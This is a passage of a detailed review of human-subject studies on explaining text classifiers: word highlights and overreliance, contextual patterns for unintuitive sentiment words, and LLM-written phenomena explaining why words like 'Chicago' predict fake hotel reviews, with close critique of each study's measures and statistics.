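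Showing people similar biographies, without highlighting any text, sometimes gave a clear warning that the classifier might be wrong. People made 39 judgements about mislabelled biographies with this help. In ten of these, the classifier had also mislabelled both similar biographies, and people answered correctly in nine of the ten. The classifier never mislabelled both similar biographies when it was right about the one being judged. Lai and Tan's similar hotel reviews could not give such a warning through their true labels, because one was always genuine and the other deceptive, which may be why they did not reduce overreliance.

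The biography experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the highlights, because no group saw only the label. Carton and colleagues had found that a label by itself can lead people to a wrong answer. The comparison between highlights and similar biographies is fairer, since both came with a label, but it depends on only 13 people.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare only people who saw the label. The table shows how average accuracy changed when researchers added highlights to the information participants already had.

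| Study | Information already shown | Change in accuracy, in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | Label | −0.1 | No |
| Qu and colleagues, film genres | Label | +2.7 | No |
| Qu and colleagues, film genres | Label and confidence | +4.5 | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Label and confidence | −1 | No |

None of these studies found a significant gain from showing highlights with the label rather than the label alone. The main conflict is between the film genre and beer review studies, in which adding highlights to confidence scores produced different results.

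Highlighting sentences instead of words might explain this, because it encourages people to read "agent" together with "insurance" rather than alone. But no study compared the two with the same classifier and texts. Carton and colleagues compared phrases with single keywords and found no significant difference.

People's skill at the task does not explain the conflict well. Participants in the beer experiment were good at the task and gained nothing from highlights, while those who judged film genres did only slightly better than chance and gained something. Skill did matter within the biography experiment. When a wrong label came with highlights, people who had judged the biography correctly alone were right again only 41% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had been wrong.

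A better explanation is how clearly the highlighted text reveals the error. A highlighted mention of an insurance agent is obviously poor evidence that a film is a crime film. In a mixed beer review, the highlighted praise may be real, and the classifier's mistake is to give it more weight than the complaints. Highlighting that praise makes the wrong label more convincing. With toxic comments, even careful readers may not be able to tell whether 40% or 60% of people would object.

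The kind of error also matters. In the film study, every classifier mistake was a wrongly assigned genre, so there was usually some weak evidence to highlight, and participants never had to find a missed genre. The toxicity experiment included both kinds of error, and its highlights seem to have made people overlook insults that the classifier had missed.

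## Explaining why "problems" predicts a positive review

An odd-looking highlight can signal a mistake, like the insurance agent in the "Crime" film, or it can mark a word that predicts the label for a good reason. In a 2024 study with 300 crowdworkers, Qu and colleagues tested whether information about the training data helps people understand such words. The idea came partly from their graduate courses in text mining, where important words often puzzled the students.

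The study covers unintuitive features that reflect how people write, not accidents in the data. One example is "fit", which predicts a negative review of a car product. Customers tend to use the word when a part did not fit. They rarely mention that a part fit, because they expected it to.

### Finding words that surprise people

Qu and colleagues used Amazon reviews from five product categories: automotive, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. They counted one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. For each category, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 200,000 reviews, half of them positive, and tested it on another 10,000. Every classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

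The classifiers used TF-IDF values for single words and excluded very common words such as "the". Standard lists of such English words also include "no" and "not", so the input probably left out the "no" in "no problems", which best explains why "problems" predicts a positive review.

From each classifier, the researchers took the 200 words with the highest weights, which count most towards "positive", and the 200 with the lowest, which count most towards "negative". Many of these words, such as "great" and "terrible", need no explanation. To find the surprising ones without asking people about all 2,000 words, the researchers used the language model BART as a zero-shot classifier, which assigns labels without training on examples of the task. BART can estimate whether one text follows from another. The researchers used it to estimate the probability that each word is positive in Amazon reviews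 of that kind of product.

A word counted as unintuitive if its weight contradicted BART's estimate, as when a word that predicts positive reviews had a probability below 0.2 of being positive, or a word that predicts negative reviews had a probability above 0.8. A word also counted as unintuitive if the estimate was between 0.2 and 0.8, which the researchers took to mean that the word does not clearly suggest either label.

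The first part of the experiment checked BART's estimates against people's intuitions. Each participant judged ten words as positive, negative or "not sure", so that five people judged each of 600 words. Qu and colleagues turned the five answers into a score:

human score = (number who chose "positive" + 0.5 × number who chose "not sure") / 5

If one person chose "positive", two chose "not sure" and two chose "negative", the score would be 0.4. The correlation between the human scores and BART's estimates was 0.91, which is high, especially since a score based on five people is imprecise. But the researchers chose words from across the whole range of BART's estimates, and including many obvious words tends to raise a correlation. The result shows that BART can separate words that seem positive from words that seem negative, but it is weaker evidence about the words in the middle of the range,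 which were also used in the main experiment.

For that experiment, the researchers chose 40 new words in each category, half predicting positive reviews and half predicting negative ones. They kept only words whose removal made a logistic regression classifier significantly worse.

### Building contextual patterns

To show why a word goes with a label, Qu and colleagues wrote a program that finds contextual patterns in the training reviews. For a given word and label, it works as follows:

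1. Take every training review with that label that contains the word.
2. In each review, build longer and longer phrases by adding the words to the left and right, up to five on each side.
3. Use BART to estimate the probability that each phrase expresses the label, and keep the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. If no phrase passes, the review supplies no pattern.
4. From all the phrases kept, choose the most frequent.
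5. Add further phrases that are both frequent and different in meaning from those already chosen.

Suppose a positive review contains the sentence "I fitted these without any problems last weekend." The program starts with "problems", and BART might give it a 0.05 probability of being positive. "Any problems" might score 0.10 and "without any problems" 0.93. The program would keep this last phrase. "Without any problems last weekend" might also pass, but the extra words explain nothing more.

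The fifth step adapts maximal marginal relevance, a method for avoiding repetition in search results. In its usual form, the method gives each candidate the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to an item already chosen,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety. Here, frequency takes the place of relevance. To measure similarity, the program uses another language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the program has already chosen "no more problems". "No problems" might have a frequency score of 0.8 but a similarity of 0.9, for a total of −0.05. "Without any problems", with 0.6 and 0.5, would total 0.05 and come next, although it is less frequent.

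The table shows some of the patterns that the program found.

| Word | Under "positive" | Under "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| problems | "without any problems", "no more problems" | "problems since", "problems with" |
| minutes | "installs in minutes", "5 minutes to install" | "didn't last 5 minutes", "broke within minutes" |
| star | "5 star", "star rating" | "half star", "one star" |
| money | "good value for money", "worth the money" | "want my money back", "waste of money" |

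The word "minutes" shows why the training data matters. It predicted positive reviews of automotive products, where customers wrote about quick installation, but negative reviews of pet products, where they complained about things that soon broke. No definition of "minutes" could explain both associations, so someone has to look at how customers use the word in each kind of review.

The patterns explain the reviews better than they explain the classifier. The logistic regression classifier adds up the weights of single words and has no weight for "without any problems". A different model, BART, is used to select the phrases that express the label. A pattern can therefore correctly show why "problems" got a positive weight, but the classifier does not use the phrase to classify a new review.

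### Six groups and three measures of understanding

In the main experiment, each participant judged four unintuitive words, two that predicted positive reviews and two that predicted negative ones. The researchers divided the participants into six groups of 50:

| Group | Information about each word |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Examples | 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews containing the word, chosen at random |
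| Patterns | Up to five patterns for each label, with three reviews for each pattern |
| Label counts | A pie chart of the positive and negative shares of training reviews containing the word |
| Examples and label counts | Both of the above, with the number of positive and negative reviews |
| Patterns and label counts | Both of the above, with the number of reviews for each pattern |

Every group judged the same 200 words, so differences between groups cannot come from one having easier words. But only one person in each group judged each word, so while the experiment can compare the tools' average effects, it cannot reliably show which words a particular tool helped with.

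For each word, participants moved a slider between very negative and very positive. The slider had no midpoint, so they had to choose a side. They then listed "scenarios", situations in which a reviewer might use the word to express that sentiment. Finally, they said whether the AI system should treat the word as strong evidence for the chosen sentiment. They also rated their confidence in their answers.

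The researchers scored understanding in three ways:

- **Sentiment judgement:** whether the participant chose the same label for the word as the classifier.
- **Feature consideration:** whether the participant chose the right label and also said that the system should treat the word as strong evidence.
- **Listed scenarios:** what share of the participant's scenarios were valid. A valid scenario had to contain the word, make sense in a product review and fit the sentiment that the participant had chosen.

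Participants listed 3,447 scenarios, or almost three per word. Three of the researchers tested the scoring rules on 30 lists, and one researcher then scored the rest. The three reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What each kind of information changed

Participants given no information chose the right sentiment 50% of the time and met the stricter feature-consideration standard 25% of the time, the same rates that guessing would produce. The table shows which groups did significantly better than this baseline.

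| Group | Sentiment judgement | Feature consideration | Valid scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Label counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and label counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and label counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qu and colleagues conclude that combining label counts with examples or patterns works best. Only the group with patterns and label counts improved on all three measures, so the evidence is stronger for that combination. But they compared each group only with the baseline and did not test whether the combination did significantly better than patterns alone, which just missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold for feature consideration.

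For the same reason, the results do not establish that patterns produce better scenarios than examples do. Qu and colleagues suggest that they do, because patterns with label counts brought a significant improvement and examples with label counts did not. But examples alone also brought a significant improvement. Adding a pie chart of label counts might have distracted people from the reviews, or the difference might be due to chance.

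The groups differed more clearly in the questionnaire at the end. Participants who saw only the label counts had judged the words more accurately, but they did not give significantly higher ratings for understanding, helpfulness or trust. Both groups that saw combined information rated all three higher and also found the system easier to use. No group became significantly more confident in its answers about the words, and none reported a heavier or lighter workload.

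Before filling in the questionnaire, participants saw their own answers next to the classifier's. Those who had done well might have rated the system highly simply because they had agreed with it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the group with only label counts also agreed with the classifier more often but did not rate it significantly higher. The result for helpfulness is harder to interpret because the baseline group had no tools to rate.

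Participants who saw examples or patterns, alone or with label counts, spent longer choosing a sentiment than the baseline group, but those who saw only the pie chart did not. Over all the questions about a word, only the group with examples alone was significantly slower than the baseline, and the extra time did not significantly improve its sentiment judgements.

### How much of the answer was on the screen

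The pie chart nearly gives away the answer to the first question. If it shows that 64% of reviews containing "problems" are positive, as in the invented data used earlier, a participant can choose "positive" without thinking about the word. This resembles label leakage, except that the chart reveals the label of a word instead of a text. A better score in the three groups with label counts shows that people read the chart and believed it over their first impression. This is informative because they could have dismissed the association as an error, but it does not show that they understood the cause.

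Examples had the opposite disadvantage, because participants always saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, however unequal the real numbers were. If 64% of reviews with "problems" are positive, 50 reviews chosen without regard to their labels would include about 32 positive ones, and a careful reader might notice the imbalance. Qu and colleagues' equal samples removed that clue, so the fact that examples did not improve sentiment judgements is weak evidence of how well a representative sample would work.

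The patterns did help people choose the right sentiment, although that display also gave similar space to both labels. The display may have hinted at the direction, because a word could have fewer than five patterns under one label. Or short phrases may make the common use easier to recognise. Someone who reads "no more problems" may remember writing something similar in a review, but could easily miss the same words among 50 complete reviews. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. The group with patterns also saw up to 30 complete reviews, so its advantage does not show that phrases alone would be enough.

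Showing participants patterns nearly gives them the answer to the question about scenarios. The researchers told participants that a scenario could be a phrase, so someone who had just seen "without any problems" could repeat it and get credit. The baseline group had to think of such phrases on their own. So the differences between groups partly reflect which answers each display contained.

### What counts as a valid reason

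A valid scenario had to fit the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that sentiment was wrong. For example, someone who said "problems" was negative and wrote "I had problems with the battery" would have given the wrong sentiment but a valid scenario. The measure therefore shows whether people can imagine the word being used in a certain way, but not whether they know why the classifier associates it with a label. Counting valid scenarios only when the sentiment was also correct would have come closer to measuring that.

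The content of the scenarios points to the same difficulty. Qu and colleagues sorted all 3,447 by the kind of reason they gave:

| Kind of reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An example of the word in use | 3,030 | 87.9% |
| The word's meaning or typical use | 347 | 10.1% |
| What a reviewer implies by mentioning it | 56 | 1.6% |
| Grammar, such as tense or singular and plural | 11 | 0.3% |
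| The label counts alone | 3 | 0.1% |

An example is enough to explain some words, and "no problems" shows how a word that sounds negative can appear in praise. But "problems with" shows its use in complaints equally well, and neither phrase shows which use is more common. Patterns show how reviewers use the word and label counts show which label it appears under more often, which is one reason to expect the two to work well together.

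Other words can't be explained from any single example. For these, some participants considered why a customer would mention something in the first place. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", which explains why a mild compliment might predict a bad review. Another argued that people are more likely to complain about something as small as a seal than to praise it. Participants reasoned this way in only 56 scenarios, although explaining "fit" requires the same kind of reasoning.

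The researchers treated the three answers based only on label counts as invalid. One of these participants had only noticed that "zipper" appeared more often in negative reviews. Such answers were rare, but the instructions asked for phrases, sentences or explanations, so many people who relied on the chart would probably have written an example anyway.

### Why "yes" was always correct

The question about strong evidence has a more serious weakness. The correct answer was always "yes", because the researchers had kept only words that improved the classifier. Participants did not know this, but someone who always answered "yes" and guessed the sentiment at random would still score 50% on feature consideration, twice the baseline, without having learned anything about the words.

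Something like this may have happened in the group with examples. They did significantly better than the baseline on feature consideration, but not on sentiment judgement, which is half of the same measure, so at least part of their gain probably came from a greater willingness to say "yes". Reading many real reviews that contain a word may make the word seem important, whichever label people choose for it.

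A tool that made people accept every word would score well on this measure. People checking a real classifier need to tell good evidence from bad. To test whether the tools help with that, researchers would also have to include words that the classifier should not rely on, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. Label counts would make "Posting" look like excellent evidence, but examples or patterns might show that its link to the label is accidental.

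In a statement about possible harms, Qu and colleagues point out that people who saw only label counts accepted a word as strong evidence more often but were not significantly better at giving valid reasons. They warn that numbers alone may lead people to "superficially accept" that a classifier is working properly, and recommend showing examples or patterns as well. Their results support the warning, though the results for the examples group suggest that text can also increase acceptance without improving judgement.

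It is also debatable whether "yes" is the right answer. The question was whether the system *should* treat the word as strong evidence, and that depends on what the system is for. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should indicate the label if the aim is to build a machine that understands language. Even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that such words are useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

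Qu and colleagues used the second standard. They tested each word and found that removing it made the classifier worse, which is a sound reason to keep the word. But a participant could understand "problems" and still answer "no", because the word means opposite things in "without any problems" and "problems with". The patterns show this contrast, which might be why people who saw only patterns narrowly missed a significant gain on feature consideration, despite doing better on sentiment. If so, the scoring counted some thoughtful answers as mistakes.

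### How unintuitive the words were

Qu and colleagues interpret the baseline's 50% accuracy on sentiment as confirmation that the words were unintuitive. Accuracy would have been higher if the words had been obvious. But if all the words had been like "problems", whose ordinary meaning suggests the wrong label, participants who followed their intuition should have scored below chance.

The selection rules are a likely explanation. They allowed any word with a BART estimate between 0.2 and 0.8, including some whose estimates leaned towards the correct label. For example, a word with an estimate of 0.75 could qualify even if it predicted positive reviews. The average therefore combines words that misled people with words that left them unsure or suggested the correct label. Some participants may also have suspected a trick and chosen the less obvious answer.

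These groups may need different explanations. Someone who is sure that "problems" is negative has to give up a belief, while someone with no opinion about "minutes" only needs information. Reporting results separately for contradictory and ambiguous words would have shown whether the tools can correct a wrong intuition as well as inform people who have none.

### From words to predictions

Participants judged words one at a time, without seeing a review that the classifier had labelled. They never had to guess what the classifier would predict or decide whether to accept a prediction. The study therefore tests whether people can learn that a word goes with a label and suggest why, but not whether this knowledge helps them understand a prediction.

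Knowing the reason could even make someone worse at predicting the classifier's output. A reader who has seen "problems with" listed under "negative" would reasonably expect that phrase to lower a review's score, but the classifier still counts "problems" there as positive. The reader would understand customers better than the classifier does, and might be good at spotting its mistakes, but could not predict those mistakes from the patterns alone.

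People using a classifier in practice would also have to notice which words need explaining. In the experiment, the researchers picked out the unintuitive words and asked about each one. Qu and colleagues suggest that future displays could encourage people to notice and investigate such words. They also caution that their tools may not work for more complex tasks or classifiers.

A contextual pattern contains at most five words on either side of the word it explains, which is one reason for caution. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) note in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* that nearby words can reveal negations such as "no problems" but may miss writing habits that extend beyond the immediate context. For example, the pattern "didn't fit" could show what unhappy customers write, but no phrase from a review can show that happy customers usually don't mention fit.

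## Explaining why "Chicago" predicts a fake review

The few words around "Chicago" are unlikely to show why it predicts a fake hotel review. A real guest and a paid writer could both write "our weekend in Chicago", but they would differ in what else they mention. A language phenomenon can describe the whole review. Lai, Liu and Tan took such descriptions from research papers for their guidelines, but none of the guidelines mentioned city names. Qu, Guo and Wang instead had a language model write new descriptions to explain the words a classifier had learned.

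### Conjecture and validation

Qu, Guo and Wang started with 30 stable predictive words from a logistic regression classifier that uses only single words as features. Stability matters because a word can get a large weight by chance, and a language model will explain a chance pattern as readily as a real one. The language model then suggested writers' habits that might explain the words, which led to nine phenomena. The researchers tested whether these phenomena helped to separate genuine reviews from deceptive ones.

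The test is necessary because a plausible reason is easy to write. A language model asked why "elevator" predicts fake reviews might answer that liars add technical details to sound convincing. If asked instead why the word predicts genuine reviews, it might answer that only real guests have waited for an elevator. Both answers sound reasonable, so finding out whether either is true requires checking the reviews.

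A language model could also look for patterns in the reviews themselves, without a classifier, but weak patterns are hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose a word appears in 40% of fake reviews and 25% of genuine ones. In a sample of ten of each, there is about a 30% chance that the word would be no more common among the fakes. In a sample of 800 of each, it would appear in about 320 fake reviews and 200 genuine ones, a clear difference. A classifier trained on the full collection can pick up many such words, and the language model then has to explain only those.

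### Did the classifier's words help?

Qu, Guo and Wang compared three lists of phenomena written by a language model, one based on the predictive words, one on a sample of reviews, and one on the model's prior knowledge of deception. They put each list in the instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, and had it classify the Chicago reviews. The published rates fit a test on 800 fake and 800 genuine reviews, and the counts in the table are calculated from those totals.

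| Source of the phenomena | Accuracy | Fakes caught, of 800 | Genuine reviews called fake, of 800 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled reviews | 62.7% | 374 | 171 | 0.56 |
| Prior knowledge | 59.9% | 434 | 276 | 0.57 |
| Predictive words | 69.6% | 467 | 153 | 0.66 |

With the phenomena based on predictive words, Haiku caught the most fakes and wrongly flagged the fewest genuine reviews. The lead of almost seven points over the list from sampled reviews is about four times its standard error, so the choice of reviews to classify is unlikely to explain it. But the lead might depend on which lists were tested. The language model conjectured its phenomena in response to a single prompt, which Qu, Guo and Wang acknowledge as a limitation, and a second attempt could have produced a better or worse list. Testing several lists from each source would show how much the results vary.

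The comparison also favoured the predictive words because they came from a classifier trained on labelled Chicago reviews, and Haiku then classified reviews from the same collection. The language model was given none of the collection when it used prior knowledge, and only a small part when it used sampled reviews.

The prior knowledge may not have been entirely separate either. Ott and colleagues published their hotel reviews in 2011, and Lai, Liu and Tan published an explanation of "Chicago" in 2020. Both may be in the internet text used to train a language model. A list containing "chicago" and "husband" could then prompt the model to repeat the published explanations, which it might not do when asked about deception in general. The experiment does not rule this out. A newly collected set of reviews would better test whether a language model can work out why a word predicts a fake review.

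Even the best list did much worse than Ott and colleagues' simple word-based classifier, which was built from the positive half of the collection and was right 88% of the time. Much of what such a classifier learns is evidently lost when one language model turns its words into a few general descriptions and another applies them. Newer language models might lose less, so Haiku's scores are useful mainly for comparing the three lists.

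### Hotels in other cities

The word "Chicago" should be of little use for judging reviews of hotels in other cities, but fake reviewers there might still have the habit of naming the city, since someone who has never visited Houston may fall back on naming Houston. Testing this requires reviews of hotels outside Chicago, and Qu, Guo and Wang tested the phenomena on such reviews.

| Information used | Accuracy | F1 |
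|---|---|---|
| No phenomena | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Phenomena alone | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Phenomena and predictive words | 0.78 | – |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other, because one score rises while the other falls. F1 ignores genuine reviews that are correctly recognised, so it can rise when a system simply calls more reviews fake. In terms of the number of fakes caught, it is

F1 = 2 × fakes caught / (2 × fakes caught + all mistakes).

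Accuracy and F1 together determine the number of fakes caught. Out of every 100 reviews, an accuracy of 0.74 means 26 mistakes, and an F1 of 0.70 then implies about 30 fakes caught. The phenomena alone led to 28 mistakes and about 42 fakes caught.

Assuming half of the reviews were fake, the share of fakes caught rose from about 61% to 84%, but the share of genuine reviews wrongly called fake also rose, from about 13% to 40%. The phenomena led to many more reviews being called fake without making the classification more accurate. F1 can be misleading here because calling every review fake would give an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced Chicago collection, slightly higher than Haiku's 0.66 with its best list.

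The combined accuracy of 0.78 is better evidence that the phenomena are useful, because it is four points higher than the score without them. It is also six points higher than the score with the phenomena alone, so the individual words carried information that the descriptions left out. Readers may also need both, since the phenomenon explains the word and the word gives an example of it.

### When a true phenomenon is the wrong reason

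Qu, Guo and Wang conclude that the phenomena are largely not made up and reflect real patterns in the reviews. Their tests support this conclusion for the lists as a whole. But a phenomenon can distinguish fake reviews from genuine ones without explaining why a particular word does. For example, if fake reviews contained more superlatives, that would help to classify them, but it would not explain why "Chicago" predicts a fake review.

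Splitting the reviews in two ways at once would test the explanation itself. In the invented data below, the proposed explanation is that people who never stayed at the hotel write about the trip instead of the building.

| Reviews | Fake, among those with "Chicago" | Fake, among those without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 280 of 400 (70%) | 520 of 1,200 (43%) |
| Mostly about the trip | 256 of 320 (80%) | 256 of 320 (80%) |
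| Mostly about the building | 24 of 80 (30%) | 264 of 880 (30%) |

"Chicago" is a clear sign of a fake across all the reviews, but it makes no difference among reviews of the same kind. The word predicts fakes here only because it appears more often in reviews about the trip, which are more often fake, so the phenomenon explains the whole association. If "Chicago" had still predicted fakes among reviews of the same kind, the phenomenon would have explained at most part of the association.

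Such a table could also show that a plausible explanation is false. If superlatives were equally common in reviews with and without "Chicago", sorting the reviews by superlatives would leave the association between "Chicago" and fake reviews almost unchanged, even if superlatives predicted fakes well on their own.

### Teaching people to spot fakes

*Understanding the Effects of Explaining Predictive but Unintuitive Features in Human-XAI Interaction* (2025), by Qu, Arguello and Wang, tested the phenomena in a crowdsourced study of 220 participants, who learned to detect deceptive hotel reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang report that participants who saw the phenomena became significantly better at detecting deception without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words.

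Working without help is a demanding test of explanations, because people cannot succeed by copying a predicted label or counting red words. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues note that people's own abilities often do not improve, and may even decline, when they rely on AI for support, even if it gives informative explanations.

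The closest earlier comparison, in Lai, Liu and Tan's first large experiment, found no such benefit. Adding the guidelines to the spaced examples raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. With 80 people in each group and 20 reviews per person, chance alone gives that difference a margin of error of at least 3.4 points either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of almost five. A modest benefit would be consistent with both studies' results.

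The phenomena may also have been better teaching material than the guidelines. The language model wrote them to explain specific words that people saw, such as "Chicago", while the guidelines came from papers about other classifiers, so readers had to work out how they applied to those words.

Qu, Guo and Wang take the result as evidence that people absorb the phenomena more easily than the words. That is one possible cause, but people who saw the phenomena also received more information. A list containing "husband" and "chicago" does not include the claim that people who invent a stay write about their companions, so the group that saw the phenomena could have done better simply because they had been told more about fake reviews. To separate the two causes, researchers could give another group equally long descriptions that are false or irrelevant. They could also test phenomena that a language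 model writes from its prior knowledge, without the classifier's words. If people learned just as much from those, the classifier's words would have added nothing.

Extra reading time alone probably did not produce the gain, because when Qu and colleagues showed people 50 example reviews, they took longer but did not judge sentiment any better. The extra content might still have produced it, since a phenomenon states the pattern that readers would have to find for themselves in example reviews.

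Teaching people about fakes can also make them more suspicious without making them better judges. Kronrod (2019) describes participants who became more suspicious and labelled more reviews as fictitious, but whose overall detection rate did not improve. The phenomena had a similar effect on the classification of reviews from other cities. Most of the phenomena describe what to look for in a fake, or can be read that way, and a reader looking for such signs will find some in almost any review, since an honest guest may well mention a husband, a birthday and the name of the city.

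Overall accuracy can reveal only part of this problem. For example, people might catch 50% of fakes and wrongly accuse 40% of genuine guests, which gives an accuracy of 55% when half the reviews are fake. If a lesson raised those rates to 70% and 50%, their accuracy would rise to 60%. On a website where only one review in ten is fake, the same change would lower their accuracy from 59% to 52%, because far more of the reviews are genuine. Whether a lesson helps real customers therefore depends on how common fakes are, so researchers need to report both kinds of mistake.

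### How readers use a word and a reason

A lab study with eight people looked more closely at how readers respond to these explanations. Its findings cover readers' guesses about why a word is predictive, their reasoning about patterns, how they compare the explanation with their own rules of thumb, and their trust.

People naturally guess at a reason when a word is marked without one, as participants did in Lai, Liu and Tan's think-aloud study. An invented reason can help them remember the word but still lead to mistakes. For example, a reader who sees "husband" correctly marked as deceptive might decide that companies pay married women to write reviews, and so trust a fake review about a birthday trip with friends.

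Reasoning about patterns could prevent that mistake. "Husband", "business" and "vacation" all fit the idea that someone who never saw the hotel writes about the reason for the trip, though the words look unrelated on a list. A reader who knows this can apply it to "honeymoon" or "my sister", which may not be on the list. Researchers could test for this by choosing fake reviews that contain none of the 30 words but show the same patterns. People who had understood the patterns should still do better than chance on these reviews, unlike people who had only memorised the words.

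Readers also have their own ideas about fake reviews, for example that they are short or full of exaggerated praise. The biography study by Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that people use to judge a classifier's prediction, which concern the right answer, which features matter, and the limits of AI. The word "Chicago" alone is hard to judge as a feature, because most people have no opinion about whether a city's name matters. A phenomenon gives readers a claim about writers that they can compare with their experience.

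That comparison does not always lead to the truth. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* set out to test the hypothesis that people with an intuition about a task agree with a model more often when its explanation fits that intuition. Chen and colleagues also expected people to agree with a model more often when they lack the intuition to judge whether it is correct. If both hypotheses hold for fake reviews, readers will readily accept a phenomenon that repeats what they already believe, such as that fakes exaggerate, and may resist one that contradicts it, even though they could learn more from the second. An explanation could address the conflict openly, for instance by saying that naming the city may seem to show local knowledge, but that guests in the training reviews more often described the room. The work by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that such contrasts can improve people's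 skills.

A phenomenon could increase readers' trust because they have checked it against their experience, which is a good reason, or only because it is well written. Asking readers whether they trust the classifier does not distinguish between these reasons. One could test this by giving some readers a false but equally well-written phenomenon and seeing whether their trust falls.

Eight people are enough to discover ways of thinking that a questionnaire would miss, but too few to show how common they are. If 30% of readers behaved in a certain way, a sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. The sample is also too small to establish preferences. If seven of the eight preferred the phenomena to the words, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

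The order of the phases is also a problem when the same people use both kinds of explanation. If everyone sees the words first and the phenomena second, practice could explain any improvement, and people might guess that the researchers expect them to prefer the newer display. Starting half of the participants with each display would balance the effect of practice, but those who began with the phenomena would still remember the reasons when they saw only the words, which would hide some of the benefit. The crowdsourced comparison is more convincing on this point because it compared people who had seen the phenomena with others who had seen only the words.

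### True of the reviews, but not of the classifier

Like contextual patterns, the phenomena describe how people write, not how the classifier uses a word. Two invented sentences show how far apart the two can be:

- "Our anniversary trip to the Windy City was magical." The sentence is about the trip and mentions no detail of the hotel, so it fits the phenomenon. But the word "Chicago" is missing, and the classifier cannot count it.
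- "From the fourteenth floor we could see half of Chicago, but the bathroom was small." The sentence is full of concrete detail, which suggests a real stay. The classifier still counts "Chicago" towards "deceptive", exactly as it would in a fake.

In both cases, a reader who had learned only the phenomenon would misjudge how "Chicago" affects the classifier's score. But as with "problems", the reason may still explain how the word got its weight. Qu and colleagues argue that people need such background because machines learn statistical patterns, while people understand a concept through meaning, context and experience.

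Qu, Guo and Wang validated the phenomena against the reviews' true labels, so their results cannot show whether the phenomena are faithful to the classifier. A test of faithfulness would compare the phenomena with the classifier's outputs, especially on reviews it misclassifies. Researchers could rewrite reviews to remove "Chicago" but keep the phenomenon, or the reverse, and ask people which way the classifier's score will move. People who understood the classifier would base their predictions on the word, rather than on the phenomenon as people who had learned only about fake reviews would.

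How much this matters depends on the purpose. Qu, Guo and Wang suggest that the phenomena could help people judge online reviews where no classifier is available. A traveller choosing a hotel needs descriptions that are true of fake reviews, whether or not a program uses them. A moderator deciding whether to delete a review that a classifier flagged needs to know what the classifier used. If the moderator reads that the review "focuses on the trip rather than the hotel", they may believe that the classifier detected this, when it only found the words "Chicago" and "husband". It would be more accurate to tell them that the classifier counted those two words, which were more common in fake training reviews, perhaps because people who invent a stay have little to say about the building.

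## Word highlights against written explanations of fake-review predictions

Qu, Guo and Wang used a language model to suggest writers' habits that might explain the words a classifier relied on. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) instead asked people how they judge whether a review is credible, then had a language model explain its labels in those terms. Readers strongly preferred these explanations to highlighted words. But the two kinds of explanation came from different classifiers and differed in both the reasons they gave and their form, and the study measured only readers' opinions.

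### Cues from ten interviews

All ten interviewees had a university degree, and seven worked or studied in computing or human–computer interaction. They read genuine and fake reviews and said aloud what made them believe or doubt each one. The researchers grouped the answers into recurring cues.

| Cue | Suggests a genuine review | Suggests a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Language and length | Short, in everyday words | Long and elaborate, like a product description |
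| Balance | Both strengths and weaknesses | Exaggerated benefits |
| Emotion | Natural excitement | Too much optimism |
| Purpose | Sharing an experience | Repeated urging to buy |
| Photos | Casual | Polished, like studio photos |
| Story | Coherent and about the product | Contradictory or irrelevant |

Some cues could suggest either a real or a fake review. One interviewee took repeated words as a sign of real emotion but also distrusted reviews that were too positive. Another had believed a fake review because its plain, repetitive English seemed unlike something a company would pay for.

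Readers' cues show what convinces them, but may not distinguish fake reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. An explanation built on readers' own cues will sound familiar to them even if the cues are unreliable.

### From cues to explanations

The classifier was ChatGPT 5.0, a general-purpose language model, which labelled each review and explained the label in the same answer. The first prompt required it to decide whether a review was real or fake, using cues such as language style, level of detail and consistency. It then had to give at least two or three reasons, each consisting of a cue, how a reader would perceive it, and why it affected the label. If cues conflicted, it had to identify which one outweighed the other.

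A second prompt turned this answer into a message for online shoppers. It called for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" and included the first answer but not the review.

The highlights came from a different classifier. In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?*, Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues (2025) trained several neural networks on 40,000 product reviews. Half were real Amazon reviews, and two older language models, ULMFiT and GPT-2, wrote the rest. The best networks were right about 96% of the time. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to produce the highlights.

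Naveed and colleagues took three genuine and three fake reviews from the same collection. The fake reviews were therefore machine-written, but the interviewees had mostly described fakes as attempts to promote or sell something.

One of the fakes praised a children's toy. The reviewer had bought it for a daughter's Christmas present and also for a son's birthday. The written explanation appeared in a box under the heading "Why we marked this review as Fake" and gave four reasons:

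- The two presents made the story contradictory.
- Phrases such as "Great product. Great price!" were generic and repetitive.
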